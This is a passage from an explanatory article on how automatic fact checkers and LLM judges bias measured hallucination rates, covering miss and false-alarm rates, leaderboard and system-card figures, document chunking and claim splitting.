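A biased count would do little harm if it still ranked generators correctly. To test whether checkers' counts do, Godbole and Jia took pairs of generators from the eight datasets with six generators each. For every pair, they ran a standard significance test on the human labels, which gives one of three results: the first generator has the lower error rate, the second does, or the difference could easily be chance. They then ran the same test on the checker's labels and counted the order as wrong if the two results differed.

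By this standard, GPT-4 Turbo ordered 26% of pairs wrongly, averaged over the eight datasets. The paper's text gives 20% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, but the figures in its tables average 23%.

The checkers' mistakes vary greatly in seriousness. People found a significant difference in 47 of the 93 pairs in the tables. GPT-4 Turbo missed 10 of those differences and found 14 among the 46 pairs where people found none. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B missed 12 and found 8 that people had not.

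Either mistake could mislead a developer, who might dismiss a real improvement in the first case or mistake noise for an improvement in the second. But the test is strict. If a difference falls just short of significance with human labels and just reaches it with the checker's labels, that counts as a wrong order. Two separate groups of annotators would sometimes fail the test too. Labelling more claims would recover some of the missed differences.

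A checker can also prefer the wrong generator, which is a worse error but very rare in this study. Godbole and Jia's results table for RAGTruth shows one such reversal out of six pairs, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on MARCO, although a footnote in their published paper states that no checker ever reversed a significant difference.

Judging by the error rates, the reversed pair must be Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. People rejected 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's claims and 8.4% of Mistral-7B's, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa rejected 32.3% and 26.2%. The checker's counts therefore favor Mistral-7B, whose error rate was more than twice as high by the human count. This is the only reversal in 235 comparisons, which cover all five checkers and the 47 pairs of generators that people could tell apart.

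Consistent with the low number of reversals, the error rates GPT-4 Turbo gave the six generators had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human rates across six of the datasets. On MARCO the correlation was 0.90, even though GPT-4 Turbo's counts there were three to six times too high. These checkers therefore worked reasonably well for choosing between two clearly different systems, but they were much worse at measuring how large the difference was or how many errors remained.

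### Judges from 2025 and 2026

All five of these checkers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges make fewer mistakes in some tests. The lowest miss rate comes from Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to label short answers as correct or incorrect. To check its reliability, they tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, for which human labels already existed.

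| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say incorrect | 869 | 4 | 873 |
| People say correct | 83 | 897 | 980 |
| Total | 952 | 901 | 1,853 |

GPT-5 mini agreed with people on 95.3% of the answers. It missed 4 of the 873 incorrect ones, so its miss rate M is 0.46%. Its false-alarm rate F is 8.5%, and Fujikawa and Sato report that the false alarms were typically correct answers that were hedged or incompletely phrased.

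On this sample the bias is modest, with GPT-5 mini marking 51.4% of the answers as incorrect when people marked 47.1%. But nearly half of the answers were wrong, which left relatively few correct ones to flag by mistake. If M and F stayed the same for a generator with a true error rate of 5%, GPT-5 mini would report 13%. Its count would match the true rate only if that rate were 95%, so it would overcount for practically any generator.

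The false-alarm rate (F) of a single pass is probably higher than the measured 8.5%. Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 answers. Whenever GPT-5 mini flagged one, they had it re-check the answer from its own knowledge, and they discarded the answer if the second verdict was "factual". This removed 147 answers. If people had labelled all of those as correct, F would be 20.4%, and the bias would be about 11 points instead of 4. If people had labelled them all as incorrect, F would stay at 8.5%, so the real figure lies between the two.

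A larger comparison gives worse results for the same model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 short answers that three small open models gave to questions from three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. A human annotator labelled 44.6% of the answers as hallucinations because they contradicted the benchmark's reference answer or contained a specific false detail.

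Seven judges then labelled the same answers with different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as anything that the reference answer didn't support. Another used the annotator's definition and explained that a detail missing from the reference isn't necessarily false. The table gives the results for four of the judges, pooled over the three generators. The last column shows the rate each judge would report, with the same M and F, for a generator whose true error rate is 5%.

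| Judge | Definition in the prompt | M | F | Bias in points | Reported rate if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Unsupported | 3.7% | 51.1% | +26.7 | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | False | 16.5% | 11.6% | −0.9 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | Unsupported | 1.0% | 76.4% | +41.9 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | False | 11.7% | 15.2% | +3.2 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported | 10.7% | 16.8% | +4.6 | 20% |
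| Claude Opus 4.7 | False | 14.5% | 10.8% | −0.4 | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | Unsupported | 26.9% | 43.3% | +12.0 | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | False | 64.8% | 5.2% | −26.0 | 7% |

Changing the prompt moved GPT-5.4's count by almost 39 points. Not all of that difference is judge error. The reference answers are very short, often a single name, so a correct answer with one extra true detail is unsupported by the reference. GPT-5.4 applied the first definition literally, while the annotator used another. Claude Opus 4.7's count was close to the annotator's under either prompt, and Valjakka and colleagues could not establish why the two models differed. A reader who sees only "hallucination rate, judged by GPT-5.4" cannot tell which of the two counts is being reported.

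With the second prompt, the bias of GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 is below one percentage point, but this depends on the sample's true error rate, which is 44.6%. The two judges' reported rates would match the true rate at about 41% and 43%, respectively. At a true rate of 5%, both would report around 15%.

A second person labelled 300 of the answers and disagreed with the first annotator on 9.7% of them. With the second prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the first annotator on 12.4% of the 900 answers and GPT-5.4 on 13.7%, so the best judges were only slightly further from the annotator than another person was. That is a good result for labelling single answers, but it doesn't show whether a judge can measure an error rate of 5%, where false alarms make up most of the count.

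Llama-3-8B was a lenient judge. When the prompt told it not to penalise details just because they were missing from the reference, it passed almost two-thirds of the answers that the annotator had rejected. Its count for Mistral-7B's answers was 38 points too low. It had followed the same rule correctly in a few simple test cases, so Valjakka and colleagues think it has difficulty applying the rule to realistic answers. The two other small open models they tested, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, also undercounted with this prompt, by about 9 and 3 points. At a true rate of 5%, Llama-3-8B would still come closest of the four to the right total, because it rarely flags anything.

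GPT-5 mini appears in both studies. Its miss rate was 0.46% in one and either 3.7% or 16.5% in the other, depending on the prompt. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 8.5% to 51%. The questions, answers and instructions all differed, so these rates are specific to a particular judge, prompt and kind of text. Rates measured in one study can't simply be used to correct the count in another.

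## How published hallucination scores were checked against people

Checkers' error rates vary so much that each published hallucination score needs its own check against human labels. Some researchers compare the checker's total with the human total, which measures the bias directly. More commonly, researchers report how often the checker and people gave the same label, which doesn't show whether the checker counts too many hallucinations or too few.

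### FActScore's two percent

Min and colleagues had people check the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which could search the web. People rejected 57.5%, 41.7% and 28.5% of the facts respectively. Min and colleagues then built an automatic estimator and reported that its overall scores came within two percentage points of the human scores.

The simplest of the estimators tested asks a language model whether a fact is true or false, without giving it any evidence. A better one first retrieves passages from the Wikipedia page of the person the fact is about. A third hides each word of the fact in turn, measures how probable the hidden word is given the retrieved text, and flags the fact as unsupported if the average probability is too low. The last combines the second and third estimators and counts a fact as supported only if it passes both.

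The table gives each estimator's bias in points, followed in brackets by its F1 score for finding unsupported facts. ChatGPT is both a generator and a checker. Inst-LLaMA is a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Checker | InstructGPT's text | ChatGPT's text | PerplexityAI's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no evidence | −39.6 (40.0) | −31.7 (25.4) | −3.3 (25.4) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | −5.1 (87.5) | −6.8 (80.2) | −0.8 (65.8) |
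| ChatGPT, retrieval and word test | +5.2 (86.6) | +4.7 (77.8) | +8.7 (60.8) |
| Inst-LLaMA, no evidence | −7.1 (61.2) | +7.8 (52.2) | +34.7 (31.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | −14.1 (78.7) | −17.1 (61.9) | −0.1 (51.1) |
| Word test alone | −14.8 (70.0) | −13.7 (56.6) | −1.4 (51.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval and word test | +1.4 (83.2) | −0.4 (70.5) | +9.9 (53.3) |

No single row stays within two points of the human scores for all three generators. The published figure depends on using Inst-LLaMA with the word test for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT with retrieval for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues could choose this way because they already had the human scores. Someone testing a new generator doesn't have those scores, and the wrong choice can put the estimate off by up to ten points.

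ChatGPT with retrieval has the best F1 for all three generators, but each time another checker has a total closer to the human count. Min and colleagues explain that most of ChatGPT's mistakes are missed errors, while Inst-LLaMA with the word test misses errors and raises false alarms about equally often. The F1 scores and totals for ChatGPT's biographies give a rough estimate of these mistakes. Per 1,000 facts, of which 417 are errors, ChatGPT with retrieval misses about 110 errors and raises about 42 false alarms, while Inst-LLaMA with the word test misses about 124 and raises about 120. The estimate is rough because Min and colleagues computed F1 on facts that people had split and the totals on facts that a model had split.

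Some of the other small gaps are due to luck. When ChatGPT checks PerplexityAI's text without evidence, its estimate is only 3.3 points from the human figure, but its F1 is slightly below that of random guessing (25.7). Flipping a coin for every fact would give an error rate of 50%, which is closer to the human figures for both InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's text than the estimates from Inst-LLaMA with retrieval.

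The word test can only raise the error count, because a fact now has to pass two checks. It helps with errors such as the false statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Inst-LLaMA accepted this statement even with retrieved passages, apparently because of the name, while the word test flagged it using a passage that describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. But the test also raised Inst-LLaMA's error count by 10 to 17 points for every generator. This offset an undercount for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but it made the total for PerplexityAI, which had been right, too high.

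Both of the recommended estimators ranked the three generators correctly, but they were less reliable on the gaps between their error rates. PerplexityAI's error rate was 13.2 points lower than ChatGPT's by the human count, but only 2.9 points lower by Inst-LLaMA with the word test.

Min and colleagues also scored biographies by ten more language models and by human writers, for which they had no human labels. They advised users to run both estimators and report how well the results correlate. Across all 13 sources the correlation was 0.99, but the two estimators gave error rates of 27.7% and 38.4% on PerplexityAI's text.

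### Summary leaderboards and FaithBench

Hallucination rates on leaderboards for summaries are much lower. Vectara's leaderboard gave GPT-5 a rate of 1.4%, GPT-4o 1.49% and GPT-4 1.8%, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is nine summaries in 10,000.

Vectara's checker flagged only 1.4% of GPT-5's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1.4% of the faithful ones. But this low rate doesn't limit the share of hallucinated summaries that the checker missed. If it raised no false alarms, the true hallucination rate would be 2.8% with a miss rate of 50%, and 7% with a miss rate of 80%. If every flag were a false alarm and the checker missed nothing, the true rate would be zero.

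In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for some summaries from this leaderboard. They ran five popular checkers, including Vectara's own and GPT-4o as a judge, on summaries by ten language models. They kept passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, because they thought labeling obvious cases would waste people's time. After they removed passages with problems such as stray advertisements, 750 summaries remained. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported parts.

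People found an unwanted hallucination in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries and in 73% of those by Qwen2.5-7B, the worst of the ten models. Bao and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and warn that their results may not hold for all summaries, so these figures don't show that the leaderboard's rates are wrong by a factor of 30 or 40. Estimating the rate for ordinary summaries would require knowing how common hard cases are and how people would judge the rest. For instance, if the checkers disagreed on one ordinary summary in twenty and people rejected half of those, the hard cases alone would add 2.5 percentage points to the true rate, which is more than GPT-5's reported total.

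The same selection also lowers the checkers' measured accuracy. Balanced accuracy ranged from 48.7% for an early version of Vectara's checker to 62.3% for RAGAS, a tool that splits summaries into claims and has GPT-4o check them. When checkers disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong, so a set built from disagreements contains many checker mistakes. The set also leaves out most of the summaries that all five checkers passed, which is where any errors they all missed would be. FaithBench therefore can't provide the M and F needed to judge the leaderboard's totals.

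Bao and colleagues found that the checkers' usual mistake was to miss a hallucination. For nine of 13 checkers, more than 70% of the wrong labels were unwanted hallucinations that the checker had marked as consistent. If this pattern also held for ordinary summaries, the leaderboard's count would be too low unless errors were rare, but FaithBench doesn't test that.

The human rates also depend on what people count as a hallucination. FaithBench's annotators had separate labels for questionable cases and for benign ones, such as an added detail that is common knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 48% when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but 82.7% when questionable and benign ones counted too, which moved it from joint third to seventh among the ten models. The ranking otherwise broadly matched Vectara's, so FaithBench supports the leaderboard's order more than its rates.

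### Panels of judges

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses several judge models instead of one. This makes the score less dependent on any single model, but averaging the judges' rates also averages their biases, which cancel only if the overcounts and undercounts balance. If three judges are off by +10, +4 and −2 points, their average is still 4 points too high.

Accuracy depends on the judges' instructions as well as their number. Bao and colleagues tested four OpenAI models with the FACTS prompt, which makes the judge reason step by step. Balanced accuracy was 0.7 to 4.0 points lower than with a simple prompt for all four models. They suspect that the models' own reasoning led them to wrong answers. They tested only hard summaries, so the result doesn't show how far off the published FACTS scores are.

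*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate apps by looking at the screen. It reports three judges' hallucination rates separately instead of averaging them, so readers can see where the judges disagree. Each rate comes with a "credibility" score, which measures the judge's accuracy on examples labelled by experts.

| Judge | Credibility | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
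|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.814 | 54.5% | 41.3% | 57.5% |
| Seed-1.8 | 0.688 | 39.0% | 38.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.600 | 41.8% | 40.2% | 56.7% |

With Gemini 3 and Seed-1.8 as judges, the measured hallucination rates were nearly the same for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but differed by 15 points for GUI-Owl-7B. GUI-Owl-7B's rate was far higher than UI-TARS-1.5-7B's when Gemini 3 was the judge, but the two were half a point apart when Seed-1.8 was. Extra training with Jin and colleagues' method lowered GUI-Owl-7B's measured rate by 33 points with Gemini 3 as the judge and by 16 with Seed-1.8.

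Credibility measures how often a judge, on the expert examples, names a type of hallucination that the experts also found, such as a misread button or faulty logic. For the overall rate, the judge only has to decide whether there is a hallucination. Gemini 3's higher credibility therefore doesn't show that its overall rate is more accurate. A judge that always notices errors but often names the wrong type would have low credibility and an accurate count. Jin and colleagues use credibility to adjust the breakdown by type, but they leave the overall rates uncorrected.

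### Graders in system cards

AI companies publish hallucination rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card, gives these figures:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
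| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The grader behind these scores, a language model with web access, agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did. The card's section on hallucinations gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate, correction or confidence interval.

The 75% agreement rate is hard to reconcile with the published hallucination rates. Suppose people had checked a random sample of GPT-4o's claims, of which the grader flags 12.9%. Claims that only the grader flagged could then account for at most 12.9 of the 25 points of disagreement, so claims that only people flagged would make up at least 12.1% of the sample. The grader could have flagged slightly more claims than people did, but only if the two almost never flagged the same claim. For gpt-5-thinking, claims that only people flagged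 would have to make up at least 20.5% of the sample.

More likely, the validation sample contained a much larger share of flagged claims than ordinary traffic does, or people could also answer "unsure". Either way, the agreement figure doesn't describe the claims used to calculate the 4.5%.

Inspecting the disagreements was sensible, since people miss errors too. If the grader was usually right in these cases, part of the 25% is human error. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader was right. Inspecting only disagreements also leaves out claims that the grader and the human both got wrong.

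For a second test, OpenAI used prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. It replaced Min and colleagues' estimator with o3 and a browser, so their comparison with human totals doesn't apply to OpenAI's scores. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five models, including o3 itself. Near the low end of that range, a grader's false-alarm rate of 0.5% would account for about half of a reported 1%.

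Confidence intervals would account for sampling error but not for the grader's bias. OpenAI prints 95% intervals beside some results in the GPT-6 Astra card, for tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests. If a grader flags 500 of 10,000 independent claims, such an interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. But if M is 20% and F is 3%, the true error rate is about 2.6%, well outside the interval.

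Readers may also lack basic information about how a company ran its tests. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the Astra card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. Fortune also quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model thinks. Choosing the best of several results can make a model look better than it is, even if the grader is perfect.

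Other hallucination tests use fixed questions and don't split long answers into claims. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of one difficult set correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. If the remaining answers were all wrong, its error rate was 27%. This method makes it easy to see whether a model lowers its error rate by declining to answer, but the error rate still depends on marking each answer correctly.

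### What 97% agreement leaves open

A checker can agree with people much more often than OpenAI's 75% and still produce a hallucination rate with a large relative error. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images and used GPT-4 to label about 10,000 answers from each. Three experts labelled 200 examples, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%. Kogilathota and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is suitable for labelling at large scale.

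The judge agreed with people on 97% of 200 examples, so it made six mistakes. The sample was stratified, with set numbers of examples taken from different groups, but the paper doesn't give the groups or the split between misses and false alarms. The table assumes, for illustration, that half of the 200 answers were hallucinations. It shows the hallucination rate the judge would report for new text under different splits of the six mistakes.

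| Six mistakes | M | F | Reported if the true rate is 50% | If it is 10% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 6% | 0% | 47% | 9.4% | 0.94% |
| Three of each | 3% | 3% | 50% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| All false alarms | 0% | 6% | 53% | 15.4% | 6.9% |

In every row, the judge's labels match people's on 97% of the balanced sample, and its count there is off by at most three percentage points. At a true rate of 1%, the reported rate ranges from slightly too low to almost seven times too high. The judge in the middle row has no bias on the balanced sample, but it reports four times the true rate when errors are this rare.

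Some of the rates in *HALP* are this low. On questions about relationships between objects, GPT-4 flagged only 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 1,720 answers, or 0.87%. F must therefore be below 1% on these answers, so the lower two rows of the table don't apply here. But even an F of 0.5% would mean that eight or nine of the 15 flags were false. Kogilathota and colleagues told the judge to be lenient to limit false alarms, which makes that many false flags less likely but may increase the number of hallucinations it missed.

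Even with a full breakdown, a sample of 200 is too small to show that F is very low. If a judge labels 100 correct answers with no false alarms, its true F could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that F is below 1% takes about 300 correct answers with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Validation samples split evenly between right and wrong answers are therefore inefficient for checking the score of a model that rarely errs.

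### A benchmark that compares totals

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) reports both agreement and totals. The benchmark tests models with questions about audio clips, often with a false premise, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell. Its judge labels each whole answer as grounded or hallucinated, and agreed with people on 90.1% of answers in the annotated sample. Agreement between two people was about four percentage points higher.

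The reported rates are high, from 36.1% to 74.8% across ten models, so false alarms can't make up most of the count as they can when the rate is 1%. The annotated sample also seems to have had a similar mix of hallucinated and correct answers. Soi and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.797, which measures agreement beyond chance. Together with the 90.1% raw agreement, this implies a chance agreement of about 51%, which is what two labellers would get if both called roughly 40%, or both roughly 60%, of the answers hallucinated.

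The 90.1% agreement probably overstates how well the judge would do on new answers. Soi and colleagues used the annotated answers to revise the judge's instructions and supply worked examples, then chose the version that agreed best with the same annotations. Earlier versions of the scoring rubric reached 86.4% and 89.3%. Testing the judge on newly labelled answers would show how much of the improvement carries over.

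Soi and colleagues' comparison of totals is more useful. They had people and the judge label 1,000 answers from *MISHAP-Bench* and 1,000 from each of two older audio benchmarks. The judge's hallucination rates were close to the human rates on all three sets. The older benchmarks' own scoring rules gave much higher rates than people did, partly because the rules penalised answers that admitted uncertainty or corrected a false premise. The two older sets are the better test of the judge, since Soi and colleagues describe tuning it only on answers from their own benchmark.

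Each of these totals pools answers from eight models, so a judge that overcounted hallucinations for one model and undercounted them for another could still match the total. The published rates for individual models are uncorrected, and some are very close. Qwen2.5-Omni has the lowest at 36.1%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 36.5%. If the judge's bias differed by half a percentage point between the two, their true order could be reversed.

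## Why the same checker errs more on some texts than on others

A checker's miss rate M and false-alarm rate F vary with the text it checks. Across Godbole and Jia's fourteen datasets, GPT-4 Turbo missed 14.5% of the unsupported claims on FactCheck-GPT but 71.2% on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.2% on those summaries to 31.5% on ExpertQA. Kulkarni and colleagues found a similar spread for Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue. Its F1 score was 0.83 on one set of dialogues but 0.49 on another, slightly worse than random guessing.

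A checker's error count falls when it misses more errors (M) and rises when it flags more correct claims as errors (F). Wording, document length and missing evidence all affect M, F or both. The way a checker splits text into claims can also change the count, even when every label is correct.

### Copied wording and paraphrase

Godbole and Jia used ROUGE-2 precision to measure how much of each claim's wording came from its document. This is the share of the claim's pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the document. Suppose a document says "The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday." The claim "The mayor opened the old bridge on Monday" is wrong, but five of its seven word pairs are in the document, so its overlap is 71%. "The city's leader inaugurated a crossing" is correct and has an overlap of zero.

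The claims were grouped by task, and each group was sorted into five bins by overlap. In summarisation and long-form question answering, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when the overlap was low.

Copying therefore lowers a generator's reported error rate by raising M and lowering F, and paraphrasing does the opposite. Suppose one generator copies and another paraphrases, and both have a true error rate of 10%. If a checker has M = 50% and F = 3% on the first, it reports an error rate of 7.7%. If it has M = 20% and F = 15% on the second, it reports 21.5%. These rates are invented to illustrate how a developer could mistake a drop in copying for a rise in hallucination.

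The bins alone don't prove that wording causes the mistakes, because an error in copied text is often a single changed word, which could be hard to notice for other reasons. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this more directly. They took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had minimally corrected, and had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the originals while keeping their meaning. A good checker's score should rise for the corrected version and stay about the same for the reworded ones.

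Several checkers changed their scores after edits that neither fixed nor added an error. MiniCheck's score often fell when a sentence was reworded with a negation but kept its meaning, for example when "mistakenly believed the test was that day" became "did not realise the test was not that day". Most of the checkers also gave a faulty summary a much higher score after the researchers appended a random sentence from the source. This often raised the score as much as correcting the error did.

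Adding empty phrases ("the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document) raised the scores of several trained checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. Such a shift affects the error count only when it moves claims across the threshold between flagged and passed. In one hand-picked example, adding a sentence that asserted a match raised the checker AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76, which would change the claim from flagged to passed at a threshold of 0.5. In another, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just too little to change the label.

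GPT-4o-mini, the only LLM judge in the study, was much less sensitive to these edits, but it relied partly on facts learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace altered Wikipedia articles to contain false statements, then gave the judge each article with two summaries, one repeating the false statement and one giving the true fact. Only the first summary is supported by the altered article, but GPT-4o-mini scored the second higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

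A judge model that relies on what it learned in training, rather than only on the source, can miss an unsupported claim that happens to be true and flag a supported one that contradicts its training. The effect on ordinary news summaries is probably small, since few news sources conflict with what the model has learned. The risk of these errors is higher for fiction and for facts that have changed recently.

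### Long documents read in pieces

Some checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time. They cut a longer document d into K chunks, check the claim c against each, and keep the best result:

A(d, c) = max over k of A(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c)

A checker that reads a source in separate chunks passes a claim only if a single chunk supports all of it. Suppose page 2 of a report says that Okafor was born in Lagos, and page 40 says that Okafor became mayor in 1998. Together, the pages support the claim that the person who became mayor in 1998 was born in Lagos. If the checker reads the two pages in different chunks, it will probably flag the claim as unsupported.

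To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can read every document in the collection whole. They ran it once on whole documents and once on documents cut into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On documents longer than 500 words, the share of claims it labelled as supported fell by 6 percentage points on average when the documents were chunked.

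They also measured how much of a claim's word overlap is lost when the document is cut up:

R2-diff = overlap with the whole document − highest overlap with any one chunk

If R2-diff is above zero, no single chunk contains all the word pairs that the claim shares with the document. For such claims, chunking changed the label from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change happened less than 5% of the time on every dataset. When a single chunk did contain all the shared word pairs, labels changed less than 10% of the time on 9 of the 11 datasets.

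Chunking can raise F substantially. On the long documents in WiCE, the set of Wikipedia sentences, it raised F from 15.6% to 36.7% and lowered M from 13.5% to 9.4%. Across all of WiCE, it moved the checker's count from 4 points too low to 5 points too high. In MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries, people rejected 14.0% of one generator's sentences, while the checker rejected 17.2% when given whole transcripts and 29.1% when given chunks.

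The extra flags from splitting articles into chunks sometimes make the total more accurate. People rejected 17.9% of the AggreFact-CNN summaries by BART, an older summarisation model. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 9.8% of them when it checked against whole articles and 17.5% when it checked against chunks. The totals are close because false alarms again offset misses, which wouldn't hold for a generator with fewer errors.

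MiniCheck-FT5 always processes text in chunks of this size, but chunking explains only part of its overcounting. On GPT-4's business descriptions in the Yelp data, chunking raised the hallucination rate reported by Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B from 9.9% to 17.9%, still far below MiniCheck-FT5's 57.7%.

### How splitting changes the count

How a checker splits a text into claims affects both the number of claims it flags and the total that number is divided by. Suppose a generator writes that Ana Ruiz is a Chilean chemist who won the national science prize in 2011 and 2014, and that her work is inspiring. Everything is true except the 2014 win.

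| Claims taken from the text | Total | Flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factual sentence, kept whole | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Four facts: Chilean, chemist, 2011 prize, 2014 prize | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| The four, plus "Ruiz is a person" and "Ruiz won a prize" | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| The four, plus "Ruiz is a chemist who won in 2014" | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| The four, with the 2011 fact reduced to "She won it in 2011" | 4 | 2 | 50% |
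| The four, plus "Ruiz's work is inspiring" | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Only the fifth row contains a clear checking mistake, because "She won it in 2011" is true but the checker can't tell who "she" is or what "it" is. In the third and fourth rows every label is right, so a person who labelled the same claims would get the same error rate as the checker, and there would be no quantification bias. The two rates differ when people and the checker count different units.

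The share of false claims can depend heavily on whether the count uses whole claims or their parts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) introduces a set of real-world claims with labels for each whole claim and each of its parts. Of the whole claims, 20.3% are false, compared with 8.3% of the parts.

Splitting facts even more finely has a less predictable effect, because it increases the number of both supported and unsupported claims. Wanner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several splitting methods to the same biographies by 12 language models. On average, the original text supported 42.3 claims per biography from the finest method and 20.0 from the coarsest. The finest method gave a lower share of supported facts than most others. But when Jiang, Zhang and colleagues later tested it on biographies by a small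 Mistral model, the error rate was 46.1%, compared with 46.0% for the original FActScore method.

Repetition and trivial facts have a clearer effect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two models to fill biographies with statements true of almost anyone, or to repeat easy facts in different words. They scored the results with and without a filter called Core, which keeps only claims that don't follow from one another and gives no weight to claims that follow from obvious ones such as "this person exists". The table gives their scores as error rates.

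| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 46.0% | 50.4% |
| Mistral, trained to write trivial facts | 17.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat easy facts | 22.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2, trained to write trivial facts | 17.8% | 99.3% |

Without the filter, GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, appeared to make far fewer errors than ordinary Mistral. These texts were designed to exploit the score, and the filter had much less effect on ordinary biographies. It had a larger effect on ordinary medical answers, raising the error rate from 16.6% to 28.7%. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels, so the filtered figures aren't necessarily closer to a human count. They measure a different quantity, how often the generator is wrong when it says something informative.

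True but off-topic claims can also dilute the error rate. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-tested five methods for training models to make fewer factual errors. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. One method had rewarded any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained irrelevant claims.

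Opinions and vague statements usually raise the measured error rate, because no evidence can confirm them. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticise FActScore for extracting every statement, including unverifiable ones. They also found that SAFE, a checker that searches the web, removes some verifiable claims when it tries to filter out irrelevant ones. Their own method extracts only verifiable claims. A checker with that rule would leave "Ruiz's work is inspiring" out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the error rate in the example would return to 25%.

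Splitting a text into claims can also introduce errors that were not in the text. Wanner and colleagues tested a method based on sentence grammar that turned a statement about a bachelor's and a master's degree into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences supported only 86% of that method's claims. If a checker flags the rest, it counts the splitter's errors as the generator's.

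Splitters based on language models now rarely extract claims that misstate the text or lose necessary context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, which leaves out sentences whose meaning remains ambiguous even in context. The source text supported 99% of Claimify's claims, and Claimify was the least likely of the methods tested to drop context that would change the verdict. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One misstated the original response, and 13 (3.2%) couldn't be understood without it. If a checker wrongly flagged all 13, they would add about three points to the error rate, which would hardly change a rate of 40% but would more than double a rate of 2%.

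Leaving claims unsplit also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes checkers that accepted a statement with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them, which raises M. This may be one reason for GPT-4 Turbo's 71.2% miss rate on AggreFact-CNN, where each "claim" is a whole summary of about three sentences.

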